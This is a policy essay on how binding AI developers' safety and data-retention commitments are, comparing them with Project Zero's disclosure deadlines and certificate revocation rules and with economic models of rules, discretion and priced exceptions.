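The federal government may still override the state laws. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

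An executive order can't repeal a state statute. The federal government would have to persuade a court that the statute was invalid, or Congress would have to pass a law displacing it. The order didn't deter New York, where Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after it and the final amendments three months later. In July 2026 Anthropic still described one of its published frameworks as the document it uses to comply with SB 53.

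If a federal override succeeded without imposing similar duties, developers could keep their frameworks on their websites, but state law would no longer require them to follow those frameworks. The FTC could still act against deceptive claims, and EU rules would still apply to models sold in the EU.

### Does the law reward vague promises?

A law that punishes a developer for breaking its own promises gives it a reason to promise less. Suppose one company promises in its framework to test its models every three months, and another promises to test them "at appropriate intervals". Both finish a round of tests three days after the three-month mark. The first company has violated SB 53 and could face a penalty of up to $1 million, while the second has probably not violated it. Anthropic missed a testing deadline in a similar way in 2024, before the law existed.

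This problem follows from letting developers choose most of the content. *California SB 53* (2025) says in its findings that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care", but it never defines how much care is due. Legislators had a good reason to leave this open, because a statute that fixed the safeguards in 2025 could easily have required the wrong ones by the time OpenAI's first Critical model appeared in 2026.

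The small size of California's penalty weakens the incentive. One million dollars is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to be covered. MoFo's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) confirms that the state's attorney general enforces the law, and no one else can seek the penalty. A developer would probably worry more about the investigation and bad publicity than about the penalty.

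The EU's penalties are a stronger reason for caution, since a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined €600 million. But the Code also limits how vague a signatory can be. It names four risks that every framework must address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offense; and harmful manipulation. It asks for measurable risk tiers, and a signatory may proceed with a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable by criteria it set beforehand. New York could set similar limits, because its Department of Financial Services can write rules under the RAISE Act.

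Anthropic's documents are the best available evidence on whether developers respond to this incentive. In December 2025, weeks before SB 53 took effect, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with that law and others. It kept the RSP as a separate, voluntary policy. Two months later it rewrote the RSP and dropped the duty to pause.

A suspicious reader could conclude that Anthropic put only what the law required into the enforceable document and kept its more ambitious promises where prosecutors could not enforce them. The timing and the nonbinding safety goals that accompany the new RSP both fit that explanation.

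There is also an innocent explanation. Anthropic says the RSP describes what it believes best practice should be, even where that exceeds or differs from the law. If every experimental goal in the RSP became a legal duty, the company's lawyers would probably want fewer of them. The documents also cover different risks because they serve different purposes. The compliance framework covers cyber offense, radiological and nuclear threats, and harmful manipulation, none of which has a threshold in the RSP. Its categories closely match the four in the EU Code. A company that only wanted to reduce its legal exposure would not have volunteered for a code with a longer list of risks.

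Anthropic therefore had a published text on cyber risk when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic says the compliance framework sorts models' capabilities into tiers in each category and explains the company's approach to safeguards. Critics and California's attorney general could therefore check the release against the framework.

Keeping the old RSP separate from Anthropic's legal framework may have made little difference to the duty to pause. Had the RSP been that framework in February 2026, SB 53 would have made the duty harder to ignore. But the law would still have let the company remove it by replacing the framework, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic published both on the day of the change.

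The separation between the RSP and the legal framework matters more for promises made only in the RSP, which is voluntary. SB 53 penalizes Anthropic for failing to publish a Risk Report on time only if the legal framework also contains the promise to do so. But the law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to the report whichever document required it.

OpenAI likewise keeps its Frontier Governance Framework separate from its Preparedness Framework, which contains the promise to halt development of a Critical model. A prosecutor who thought OpenAI had broken that promise with GPT-6 Astra would first have to show that the promise was part of the company's legal framework, and then argue over what "halt" means.

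GovAI considers it better for a developer to be honest about its constraints than to leave commitments in place that it won't follow. If legal liability only makes companies delete promises they would have broken, the public loses very little and gets a more accurate picture of what companies will do. The public loses more when a company deletes a promise it would usually have kept. For example, a company might drop its promise to test every three months because a single late test could now bring a fine.

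## Fixed deadlines in computer security: flaw disclosure and certificate revocation

Computer security has two deadlines with much longer records than the testing deadline Anthropic missed by three days in 2024, which had existed for about a year. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, publishes each flaw after a set number of days even if the software's maker hasn't fixed it. The companies that vouch for the identity of websites must cancel faulty certificates within 24 hours or five days. People have applied both rules to thousands of cases, including some where following them was awkward and expensive.

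### Ninety days, fixed or not

For more than a decade before Project Zero existed, its researchers let software makers decide when to make a flaw public. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019). A company that thinks nobody else knows about a flaw has little reason to hurry.

Project Zero's 90-day deadline gives a software company a reason to fix a reported flaw promptly. If the company misses the deadline, Project Zero publishes the technical details, which criminals can read as well as customers. The team argues that this rarely helps attackers much, because a typical report describes only one of several flaws an attack needs, and anyone able to build the rest of the attack could probably have managed without the report.

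The rule has changed several times.

| From | Main change |
|---|---|
| February 2015 | Up to 14 extra days if a fix is about to arrive |
| January 2020 | Publication at 90 days even if the fix comes early |
| 2021 | Publication 30 days after the fix, if the fix comes within 90 days |
| July 2025 | Within about a week of each report, Project Zero announces which product has a flaw, without technical details |
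| November 2026 | Publication at 90 days in nearly every case, with no extra days |

The extra days, known as the grace period, followed a dispute. Project Zero had published flaws in Apple and Microsoft products when the companies missed the deadline, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015). One company's monthly update had been due two days after the deadline.

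Under the 2021 version of Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a company that used the grace period left its customers less time to install the fix. If a company fixed a flaw on day 47, the details came out on day 77, which gave customers 30 days to install the update. If it needed the grace period and delivered the fix on day 100, publication was still set for day 120, which gave customers 20 days.

Flaws that criminals are already exploiting have a seven-day limit. Willis (2021) added a three-day grace period for those.

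The 2025 change targeted a different delay. A chip maker may finish a fix months before the phone makers that use its chips pass it on. Willis (2025) hoped an early announcement would prompt the phone makers to ask for the fix.

### How often companies met the deadline

By 29 July 2025 Project Zero had 1,927 reports from when the grace period was available. Companies fixed 1,629 of them (84.5%) within 90 days and another 238 (12.4%) within the grace period. Project Zero published the remaining 60 without a fix. The team's headline figure of 96.9% counts both groups of fixes as on time, although about one fix in eight missed the original 90-day deadline.

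The 2026 figures look worse. By 3 November, the 90-day deadline had passed for 46 of that year's reports on Project Zero's public page.

| Time to fix or otherwise close the report | Reports | Running share |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days or less | 15 | 33% |
| 31 to 60 days | 6 | 46% |
| 61 to 90 days | 16 | 80% |
| 91 to 104 days | 3 | 87% |
| Still open on 3 November | 6 | |

Forty-six is a small sample, and one of the six open reports was only two days overdue. But the other five concern Google's own Android software or Pixel phones. Project Zero also records that three 2025 flaws in BigWave, a video component of the Pixel, took 199 to 201 days.

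Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) makes the old complaint that Google isn't a neutral party, and Google does stand to gain when customers lose confidence in a rival's product. Google publishes its own missed deadlines on the same page as everyone else's. That is a decent answer to the complaint, but missing those deadlines weakens it.

### Why the exceptions did not swallow the rule

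Most companies kept to the 90-day deadline, even though the grace period could easily have extended it to 104 days for everyone. The grace period lasted only 14 days, and to get it a company had to commit to delivering a fix within that time. Saying that it was working hard on the problem was not enough.

Project Zero, rather than the company that wanted a delay, decided whether to grant it. It marked the flaw's public page "Deadline-Grace" if it granted an extension, and "Deadline-Exceeded" if the company missed the deadline without one.

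Google went beyond these terms in 10 of 2,103 cases, and lists each one. The best known is Spectre and Meltdown, a group of flaws in processor design, which took 216 days. Four of the ten fell under the seven-day limit, which applied to far fewer flaws, so that limit was harder to keep.

Anthropic uses Claude to find flaws in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Its program for disclosing these flaws also started with a 90-day deadline, but its exceptions are much looser. Under the current text of Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company "aims" to publish on time unless it has a "compelling security-related reason" not to, and may adjust deadlines in "extenuating circumstances".

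To make the program easier to check, Anthropic publishes a ledger with a coded fingerprint of each finding. Readers can't work out the flaw from the fingerprint, but once Anthropic publishes the details, they can confirm that the details match it. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, written a few weeks after the ledger appeared, Garrity counted ten findings past 90 days and still unpublished, with 168 more due within a month. He wrote that the following month would show whether Anthropic meant to keep its policy.

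Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reported in November that some serious flaws had passed the deadline without publication, and that Anthropic was giving the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days. Anthropic didn't say how many flaws there were or why it had waited.

Anthropic may have had good reasons not to publish on schedule. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 flaws in a single year, more than twice as many as Project Zero reported in its first eleven years, and it knew of fixes for only 629. Many of the reports went to volunteers, who can't hire more staff as Apple can. Publishing hundreds of unfixed flaws could have done a lot of damage. Still, a maintainer who reads the policy now has less reason to believe the date in it, and the policy's wording lets Anthropic say that it never broke a rule.

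### What the flood of AI-found flaws changed

Project Zero and Anthropic announced shorter disclosure deadlines three days apart in November 2026. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) set publication at 90 days after a flaw is reported, falling to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and 30 days on 3 January 2028. Anthropic will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports it makes on 1 January 2027. Reports made before then keep the old deadline.

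Shortening a deadline when there is more work to do makes sense because secrecy now protects users for less time. If one model can find a flaw, so can another, including one that a criminal is using. The security researcher Himanshu Anand makes the same point in The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. The first outdated assumption he lists is that whoever finds a flaw is probably the only person who knows about it.

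A fix also reveals the flaw, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. AI has made this so quick that Silvanovich treats the delay between a fix and an attack as roughly zero. The 30 days for installing updates had therefore stopped protecting anyone.

Project Zero's reason for dropping the grace period was more mundane. The team no longer had time to discuss every request, and every dispute over whether a flaw was really fixed, with the software maker. It says it now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Its public page lists 107 reports for 2026 up to 3 November, below its long-run average of about 190 a year, but 56 of them date from 25 August or later. An exception that requires somebody's judgment can work well for years and then become unmanageable within a few months if cases rise quickly.

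Few exceptions to Project Zero's deadline remain. Flaws under active attack still follow Google's separate policy. Project Zero may publish early if the details are already public or the software maker asks it to, and it will consider exceptions for rare cases like Spectre.

The new dates will be hard to meet. Of the 46 reports in the table, companies closed only 21 within 60 days and 15 within 30. They were working to a 90-day deadline, so they can presumably go faster, but some may still miss the new dates. Software makers told Project Zero that an unachievable deadline might lead some of them to stop trying, and that an aggressive one would make them fix the flaws it reported before more serious ones reported by others. Partly for those reasons, Project Zero chose to tighten the rule in stages.

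OpenAI, by contrast, leaves its disclosure timelines open-ended by default. That puts less pressure on maintainers and means OpenAI can't miss a deadline, but it also removes the incentive that made Project Zero's rule work. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), about 20 organizations, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, launched a shared security response team in June to help maintainers of critical open-source projects.

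### The 24-hour rule for website certificates

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it checks a certificate, a small file that ties the site to the bank's domain name. Companies called certificate authorities issue these files after checking that the applicant controls the domain. Browser makers decide which authorities their browsers trust, and few websites will buy certificates from an authority that Chrome no longer trusts.

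Authorities and browser makers agree on common rules in an industry body, the CA/Browser Forum. An authority must revoke a certificate (declare it invalid before it expires) within 24 hours if someone has stolen the site's secret key or if the check on the domain was unreliable. For most other faults, such as an error in a company's address, the limit was also 24 hours until 2018, when the Forum voted to extend it to five days.

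The Forum's rules have no exception for customers who need longer. An authority can still choose to miss the deadline, but Mozilla, which makes Firefox, tells authorities that it "does not grant exceptions" and that they are responsible for the choice. The authority must explain the delay on Mozilla's public bug tracker, and its auditors must report it.

### DigiCert's missing underscore

DigiCert, one of the largest certificate authorities, discovered in July 2024 that it had been doing one of its domain checks slightly wrong for almost five years. In this check, the customer proves control of a domain by adding a random code from DigiCert to the domain's entries in the internet's address system. If the code forms part of a web address, it has to begin with an underscore.

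The underscore matters because some websites let users create addresses. If a blogging company gives each user a name in front of its domain, a user could ask DigiCert for a certificate covering the whole domain, receive a code, and register a blog with that code as its name. Sites don't normally allow names that start with an underscore, so requiring one at the start of the code prevents this. DigiCert's older software had added the underscore automatically, but part of a newer system, introduced in August 2019, did not.

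The 24-hour limit applied because the checks were unreliable under the Forum's rules, even though DigiCert thought it very unlikely that anyone had benefited from the mistake. The mistake affected 83,267 certificates belonging to 6,807 customers. On 29 July DigiCert told these customers to replace the certificates by 19:30 UTC the next day, and said that the rules allowed no delay.

Customers with software that replaces certificates automatically could do this in minutes. Others had to install each certificate by hand, sometimes on equipment they could not safely restart during working hours. On 30 July, Alegeus, which runs payment systems for health benefit accounts, obtained a temporary order from a federal court in Utah forbidding DigiCert to revoke Alegeus's certificates. As with OpenAI's deletion promise, a judge who had no part in writing the rule suspended it.

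DigiCert then let other customers in exceptional circumstances apply for more time too, up to 19:30 UTC on 3 August. It did so after talking to browser makers, and said that some operators of critical infrastructure couldn't replace their certificates in time without interrupting important services.

For those few days, cutting off a health payment system would almost certainly have hurt more people than the missing underscore. But letting a certificate authority make that judgment is a problem because its customers pay it, which gives it a reason to treat every fault as minor and every customer as an exception.

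The browser makers kept trusting DigiCert, though they had been much harsher with another authority, Entrust. A month before DigiCert's announcement, Google had said that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates after a series of failures, including a refusal to revoke about 26,000 faulty certificates on time. Mozilla soon followed, and Entrust sold its public certificate business within a year. DigiCert missed the deadline by four days for some customers and publicly explained the delay, whereas Google complained that Entrust had repeatedly promised improvements and not delivered them. An authority watching both cases could reasonably conclude that browser makers would tolerate one short, documented delay but not repeated ones.

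### Making the promise cheaper to keep

The browser makers mostly tried to make the 24-hour limit easier to meet, rather than relaxing it as the Forum had done for lesser faults in 2018. From March 2025 Mozilla required authorities to prepare and test plans for revoking large numbers of certificates at once, and to require customers to cooperate as part of their contracts. The Forum adopted a similar planning rule later that year.

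The Forum also voted in April 2025 to cut the maximum life of certificates from 398 days to 200 days in March 2026, 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. A company that must replace every certificate about eight times a year will have to automate the work, which will make emergency replacements much less of a burden. The rules no longer require revocation of certificates that last a week or less, because these expire almost as quickly as anyone could cancel them.

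This doesn't help customers whose equipment can't be automated, but it means fewer customers will have a good reason to ask for a delay.

### Who enforces, and who pays

| | Project Zero's deadline | Certificate revocation | AI developer's safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces it | Project Zero, by publishing | Browser makers, by withdrawing trust | Mostly the developer, sometimes a regulator |
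| Who pays when it is kept | The software maker and its users | The authority and its customers | The developer, and customers who wanted the model |
| How outsiders learn of an exception | Label on the flaw's page, and a list of extensions | Public incident report and audit | Often only from the developer's own reports |

Project Zero finds its promise to disclose flaws on a fixed deadline fairly easy to keep because disclosure usually embarrasses another company. Its record is worse when the late company is Google. Certificate authorities have to hurt their own customers when they revoke certificates, and they do it because browser makers can put them out of business. An AI developer that promises to hold back a model must likewise act against its own interests, by giving up revenue, but it has no equivalent of the browser makers to enforce the promise and usually decides for itself whether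 it must hold the model back.

The comparison is limited because both security rules cover a kind of event that was already understood when the rules were written. The 90-day period starts when a researcher reports a flaw, so nobody has to debate whether the event has "plausibly" occurred, as Anthropic and METR did over the pace of AI research.

Flaw disclosures and certificate revocations also happen often enough to learn from. Project Zero saw in early disputes that some fixes arrived a few days late, so it added a 14-day grace period and later counted how many companies used it. AI developers have reached their most serious thresholds only a few times. A developer that would keep its promise to respond to a threshold only half the time still has a one in four chance of keeping it the first two times, so two kept promises are weak evidence that it will keep the third.

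Data deletion is closer to the security cases, since a provider has to delete prompts every day and can set a deadline in hours. But outsiders could count Anthropic's overdue flaws from a public ledger, and they have no similar way to count prompts a provider failed to delete on time.

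## When an exception keeps a promise credible: a model applied to the cases

Project Zero's grace period lasted more than eleven years and remained an exception. Economists have studied what makes promises credible since the 1970s, mostly to explain why governments break promises about inflation.

### Why a good plan stops looking good

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of houses on a flood plain. Suppose it would be best if nobody built there, so the government announces that it won't pay for dams or levees. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they know that once the houses exist, protecting them will be worth the money. So they build, and the government pays for the levees.

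The government here acts sensibly and honestly, doing what is best at each point given the houses that already exist. But people decide where to build by guessing what the government will do later. By the time it decides, they have already built, so it has no reason to consider how their expectations of its decision influenced them. Kydland and Prescott show that when people's earlier choices depend on what they expect, choosing the best action at each moment usually gives a worse result than following a suitable rule.

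They make the same point about patents. Once someone has invented a product, the public gains if anyone may copy it, but a government that canceled patents for this reason would soon have fewer inventions. A provider that has promised to delete prompts is in a similar position. The hospital has already sent Monday's prompts, so keeping them can only discourage it from sending more.

Kydland and Prescott wanted economic rules to be simple, so that everyone would notice a departure, and hard to change "in all but emergency situations". For example, Congress could pass rules that took effect only two years later. But they didn't say who would decide what counted as an emergency. A government that could declare one whenever it liked would keep the discretion the rules were meant to remove.

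### An exception with a price

*Why Do Institutions Matter?* (Lohmann, 2003) considers central banks, which can raise employment for a while by letting prices rise faster than people expect. Once people expect the higher inflation, they build it into wages, and the country gets more inflation without more jobs. A promise to keep inflation at 2% avoids this, but would be a bad rule during a war or a bank run. The government needs exceptions for those events that don't also let it raise inflation to help its re-election.

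Her solution is a political penalty that is sometimes worth accepting but not always. The penalty comes from an audience of people who notice a broken promise and can punish it. Voters can remove a government, but few of them follow monetary policy closely enough to tell a good excuse from a bad one. Specialists can tell the difference but have less power. Germany's central bank regularly missed its money supply targets, but it explained why to the specialists who followed it, and its reputation didn't suffer.

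Lohmann also describes her 1992 model, in which a government can override its central banker but incurs a penalty for doing so. In an extreme crisis, the banker gives way just enough that the government never uses this power. An unused exception may therefore still affect what people do. OpenAI's right to withdraw zero data retention (ZDR) from a customer could work like this. A customer who expects OpenAI to use that right in a serious case has a reason to hand over the relevant prompts first.

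### A year with one promise

Suppose a developer has promised to delete its customers' prompts. Each year there is a 10% chance of an emergency, such as an attack it can stop only by keeping the prompts, and a 60% chance of a temptation, such as a project that would go faster with the data. Otherwise, neither occurs.

The amounts below are invented, in millions of dollars:

- Breaking the promise for convenience gains the developer *b* = 2.
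- Breaking it in an emergency gains *B* = 20, which is the damage prevented.
- Customers lose 5 each time the developer breaks the promise.
- Using the exception costs the developer *c*.

The developer uses the exception whenever it gains more than the *c* it gives up by doing so. If *c* is 6, the developer won't use the exception to gain 2 but will use it to gain 20. The same is true for any *c* between 2 and 20.

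| Arrangement | Damage from unanswered emergencies | Customers' losses | Gains from convenience | Average cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid promise | 10% × 20 = 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Full discretion | 0 | 70% × 5 = 3.5 | 60% × 2 = 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Exception with *c* = 6 | 0 | 10% × 5 = 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The last row assumes that the developer pays the 6 to its customers, so their gain cancels its loss. Nobody has to prove that the emergency was real, because a developer that lied about one would pay 6 for something worth 2.

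If the 6 is wasted instead, for example by making the developer close its service for a week, the exception costs 1.1 a year, still much better than the alternatives. Lowering the price to 3 would then be better, because it would still deter use of the exception for convenience and would reduce the total to 0.8. Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, likewise show that the best arrangement can include a cost that benefits nobody.

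The choice between a rigid promise and full discretion is much closer. If the chance of an emergency rose from 10% to 12%, the two would do equally well, and above that discretion would do better. People will therefore tend to want discretion if they expect many emergencies and a rigid promise if they worry more about temptation, but an exception with the right penalty for using it does better than either.

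The table also makes discretion look better than it is, because it assumes that customers stay. A group of customers who expect to lose 3.5 a year will leave if the service is worth only 3 to them. With the exception, they lose 0.5 on average and receive 0.6, so they have no reason to leave. This is the point Kydland and Prescott make about the flood plain, since customers decide what to send based on what they expect the developer to do later.

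Better engineering can also reduce the loss. Customers probably lose less when their conversations stay in their own cloud, as under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, than when Anthropic stores them. If customers lost 3 each time instead of 5, the loss would be 0.9 under discretion and 0.3 with the exception, but still 2.0 under a rigid promise.

### Emergencies that nobody listed

A contract can't list every emergency in advance. Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, ask how far the parties can fill the gaps by including a procedure for revising the terms. A priced exception is a simple procedure of this kind. The lawyers who draft it only have to allow for the possibility that breaking the promise will one day be worth more than the price. They can do this without imagining the particular emergency, such as an attack spread over hundreds of prompts.

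The parties can also agree to replace the contract with a new one, and Moore and Hart find that this severely limits what such a procedure can do. Suppose a contract requires the developer to give 12 to charity whenever it uses the exception. In an emergency, both sides would do better to cancel that term and have the developer pay 8 to the customers, who lose only 5.

Even a rigid promise might work well with a single customer, because the two sides could renegotiate it. In an emergency the developer gains 20 and the customer loses 5, so the developer could pay the customer 10 to set the promise aside. They wouldn't make that deal for mere convenience, because the developer would gain only 2. But a provider with thousands of customers can't negotiate with all of them over a weekend, and if one of them is the attacker, asking permission would also reveal the investigation.

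In *Agreeing Now to Agree Later*, Hart and Moore (2004) study contracts that rule out some outcomes without settling which of the others will happen. OpenAI's ZDR promise was like this because it ruled out storage by OpenAI but not by customers.

### When the victims are outsiders

So far the developer has counted all the damage from an emergency. But if an attacker uses the developer's model against a hospital that isn't a customer, most of the damage falls on the hospital and its patients. Suppose the developer bears only 4 of the 20, through bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit. It won't accept a loss of 6 to avoid a loss of 4, so it keeps its promise and lets the attack continue. The exception now costs 2.0 a year, the same as a rigid promise.

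Negotiating wouldn't help, because the developer would gain 4 and its customers would lose 5. The hospital would pay both of them to stop the attack, but it probably doesn't know about the attack yet.

A penalty of 3 would solve this particular problem, since it is between 2 and 4. But if the developer felt only 1 of the 20, no fixed penalty would work, because any penalty high enough to deter a breach for convenience would also deter a response to the attack.

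Someone would then have to check whether the emergency was real. Suppose the developer pays 6 when it uses the exception and gets the money back if an auditor, who is right nine times in ten, later confirms the emergency. In a real emergency, the developer expects to lose 0.6, which is less than the 1 that acting is worth to it, so it acts. If it lies about an emergency, it expects to lose 5.4 and gain only 2, so it has no incentive to lie. The audit doesn't delay the response because it happens afterwards.

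Audits cost money. Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, study someone who knows more than their supervisor but always wants to go further than the supervisor would like. They find that if an audit is cheap enough, the best rule is a limit with an escape clause. In the example here, auditing each emergency would be worthwhile at any cost below 15, because stopping the attack prevents 20 in damage and costs customers 5.

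Making the developer pay for outsiders' losses would help too. If it had to compensate the hospital in full, it would bear the full loss of 20, and the original price of 6 would work again.

### When nobody can check or collect

An exception fails completely if nobody can verify the emergency and nobody can penalize the developer. The developer then also uses the exception for convenience, and the loss in the model rises to 2.3, the same as under full discretion.

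A penalty that people impose only some of the time can fail in the same way. If customers discover one breach in four and impose a penalty of 6 for it, the developer expects to lose 1.5 per breach, which is less than the 2 it gains. Zhu found that developers often failed to disclose important changes to their safety frameworks clearly, so developers may often expect a very small penalty.

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) models a person deciding how much to let their future self spend. The future self will sometimes have good reasons to spend more, such as an illness, but will always be tempted to spend too much. If an outsider could verify the reasons, the person could write them into a contract. Otherwise, under certain conditions, the best commitment is a minimum level of savings, with complete freedom above it.

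The future self can't save less than the minimum, even with an excellent reason. Without this rule, the future self would sometimes spend more than any reason could justify. Amador and colleagues suggest that the same reasoning could apply to a cap on government spending, because governments tend to want to spend more than citizens would like.

A cap could also work for stored prompts. A contract might let a provider keep suspicious prompts for up to seven days whenever it sees fit. Suppose this reduces the customers' loss from each breach to 2 and the developer's gain from convenience to 1, and still prevents 15 of the 20 lost in an emergency. The overall yearly loss is then 1.3, which is better than under either a rigid promise or full discretion, even though nobody checks anything but the seven-day limit. The 1.3 includes the damage when the cap causes a slow investigation to fail.

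### The promises compared

The table applies the same questions to the main cases.

| Promise | Whom it protects | Who suffers if it is too rigid | What a departure costs | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ZDR contracts | Customers, and the people whose data they handle | Victims of attacks, including customers whose keys are stolen | Little, unless customers notice | Mostly Anthropic |
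| OpenAI's promise to delete chats | Users | People who need the chats as evidence | Some of the users' trust | The court, if it ordered the departure |
| Limits in Anthropic's defense contract | People whom the military might watch or attack | Troops in the middle of an operation | A call to Anthropic for permission, by the department's account | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's old duty to pause | The public | Anthropic, and customers waiting for a model | A year's work on a new policy, and criticism | Anthropic's board |
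| OpenAI's safeguards, with the clause about competitors | The public | OpenAI and its customers | A public acknowledgment | OpenAI |
| Project Zero's deadline before November 2026 | Software users | Users whose fix is a few days late | A commitment to a date, and a public label | Project Zero |
| Certificate revocation | Visitors to websites | People who depend on sites that can't replace certificates in time | A public report, and some of the browser makers' trust | Browser makers and auditors |

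The security rules fit the theory best because someone other than the company asking for more time judges the request, and the company faces a penalty that it notices. Browser makers also penalize different excuses differently, as DigiCert and Entrust found. Lohmann worries that an audience will be either well informed or powerful but not both, and browser makers are unusual in being both.

How much a company loses by making an exception to its data retention policy depends heavily on whether customers notice. Anthropic lost some business over the 30-day rule, which it announced, but apparently very little over its later, unannounced edits to the wording. If customers punish only announced changes, companies will learn to announce fewer of them.

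Placing a burden on the developer for using an exception also does nothing if someone else decides when to use it. OpenAI had strong reasons to avoid the order to preserve its users' chats and fought it, but the judge who issued the order bore none of the burden.

In the defense contract, Anthropic could refuse permission no matter how much the department offered to pay. That protects the people the limits were meant for if Anthropic judges well, but it also meant the department could not show that its need was genuine by paying more.

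### The cheapest way out

Making an exception hard to use achieves little if the developer can change the promise more easily. Anthropic, for example, rewrote its safety policy rather than invoke the escape clause. The rewrite took a year, but a company only has to do that work once and benefits from it every year afterward.

In the example with *c* = 6, the developer gains an average of 1.4 a year from the exception (10% × 14). With full discretion it would gain 3.2 (10% × 20 plus 60% × 2), so rewriting the promise to allow full discretion would be worth an extra 1.8 a year. Even if the developer lost 6 by rewriting it, it would recover that loss in less than four years, although a loss of 6 is enough to prevent any single breach for convenience.

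This helps to explain the difference between Anthropic's duty to pause and the security deadlines. A software company can't rewrite Project Zero's policy, and no certificate authority can change the revocation rules alone. But Anthropic's leaders could change the duty to pause with the approval of the company's own board.

Lohmann suggests limiting the damage from such changes with an idea from German engineering, a part designed to break first under stress so that the rest of the machine survives. Anthropic's 30-day rule worked a little like this, because it ended ZDR only for the newest models. The duty to pause was harder to separate from the rest of the safety framework. Critics had regarded it as the main promise, so losing it made them doubt the other promises.

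### Tighten freely, loosen slowly

One way to prevent easy rewrites of a promise is to let a developer strengthen it immediately but make the developer wait, say, six months before weakening it. Kydland and Prescott's two-year delay, by contrast, would apply to changes in either direction.

The idea suits a pledge to hold back dangerous models fairly well. Stricter safeguards generally protect the public, and if they prove unnecessary, the developer and its customers bear most of the burden. Temptation is most likely to influence decisions to loosen safeguards. If loosening had required a six-month wait, the version of Anthropic's policy published in February 2026 would have taken effect in August, and critics could have argued about it while the duty to pause still applied.

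Even here the rule needs an exception, since giving defenders a stronger model in an emergency is a loosening that can't wait six months.

Making safeguards slow to remove also discourages developers from trying new ones. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit a month, has a 50% chance of being useless, and takes a month to evaluate. If the developer can drop a useless safeguard right after the evaluation, it expects to waste 0.5 units. If it has to keep the safeguard for another 12 months, it expects to waste 6.5, and may never try it. Anthropic could announce its 14-day wait before using new models for research partly because it called the wait an experiment. A one-way rule would need to let developers run trials with a fixed end date.

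For data retention, people can't agree on which direction is tighter. When a provider's security team starts keeping prompts for 30 days, it tightens monitoring but takes some privacy away from a hospital whose prompts it keeps. If "tighten freely" refers to monitoring, the provider can immediately start storing everything, which is what the hospital wanted the contract to prevent. If it refers to privacy, the provider can immediately stop storing prompts but must wait six months to start again, even if it has just discovered a serious attack.

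The second version could also leave customers with less privacy. If Anthropic had needed to give six months' notice before withdrawing its temporary ZDR exemption for the Fable models, it might well have refused to offer one.

Usage policies have a similar problem, since a ban that protects job applicants can ruin a company that ranks them. A one-way rule works better for terms that the two sides mostly agree on. Strong encryption and a tamper-proof record of who reads stored prompts protect customers without making attacks much harder to find. A provider could therefore promise to add such protections immediately and remove them only after long notice.

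## How to write a commitment that can adapt

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety frameworks of 12 AI developers, all of whom planned to keep updating them. Only nine had set conditions for holding back a release, and only eight for halting development. A drafter can't stop developers from changing their commitments and shouldn't want to, but should aim to make changes easy when a new threat calls for them and hard when a commitment has merely become inconvenient.

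### Promise a result and protect its core

A law firm that asks a provider to delete every prompt within an hour may really want assurance that nobody outside the firm will read its clients' secrets. If the provider promises that result instead of a particular method, it can switch to a better method later without breaking its word.

Methods also go out of date. In 2024 Anthropic dropped a rule about using 1% of computing power to draw out a model's abilities in tests, because new research can make such rules obsolete. Magic, a developer of coding models, planned to introduce its full set of tests for dangerous abilities once a model scored 50% on a coding benchmark, so a model that was poor at coding but good at biology wouldn't have triggered them.

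Naming safeguards without saying how well they must work is no better. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a developer promises "enhanced security measures, deployment controls, and real-time monitoring" for a model that could help novices make weapons. The developer could install all of these badly and still keep its promise.

A promised result has a different weakness. The developer usually judges whether it has achieved the result, so the drafter can attach a test. Under METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a developer whose model could help amateurs make biological weapons may choose its own filters, but before release it must confirm that thousands of hours of attempts have failed to find a universal jailbreak, a general technique for getting past the safeguards. If a new model does as well on biology tests as models that other developers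 already treat as possibly dangerous, it also counts as dangerous under the framework unless later evidence shows otherwise.

The drafter can also separate a short, fixed core from details that the provider may revise. For a deletion promise, the core might be that the provider never sells the prompts or trains models on them, while the encryption method can change. Some firm promises don't depend on predicting the next threat. GovAI suggests some that Anthropic could easily have added to its 2026 policy, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals and board approval before it deploys a model above a certain capability.

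The fixed core of a commitment should include the definitions and numbers that give it meaning, because a provider could otherwise weaken the core by revising them. For example, a provider that can rewrite the glossary could later decide that "training" doesn't include "quality testing". Zhu found a similar weakening in Google DeepMind's framework. One threshold had covered models that substantially accelerate AI research, and gave twice the 2020–2024 pace as an example. A later version refers only to "historical rates", although DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds.

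### Define an emergency by its evidence

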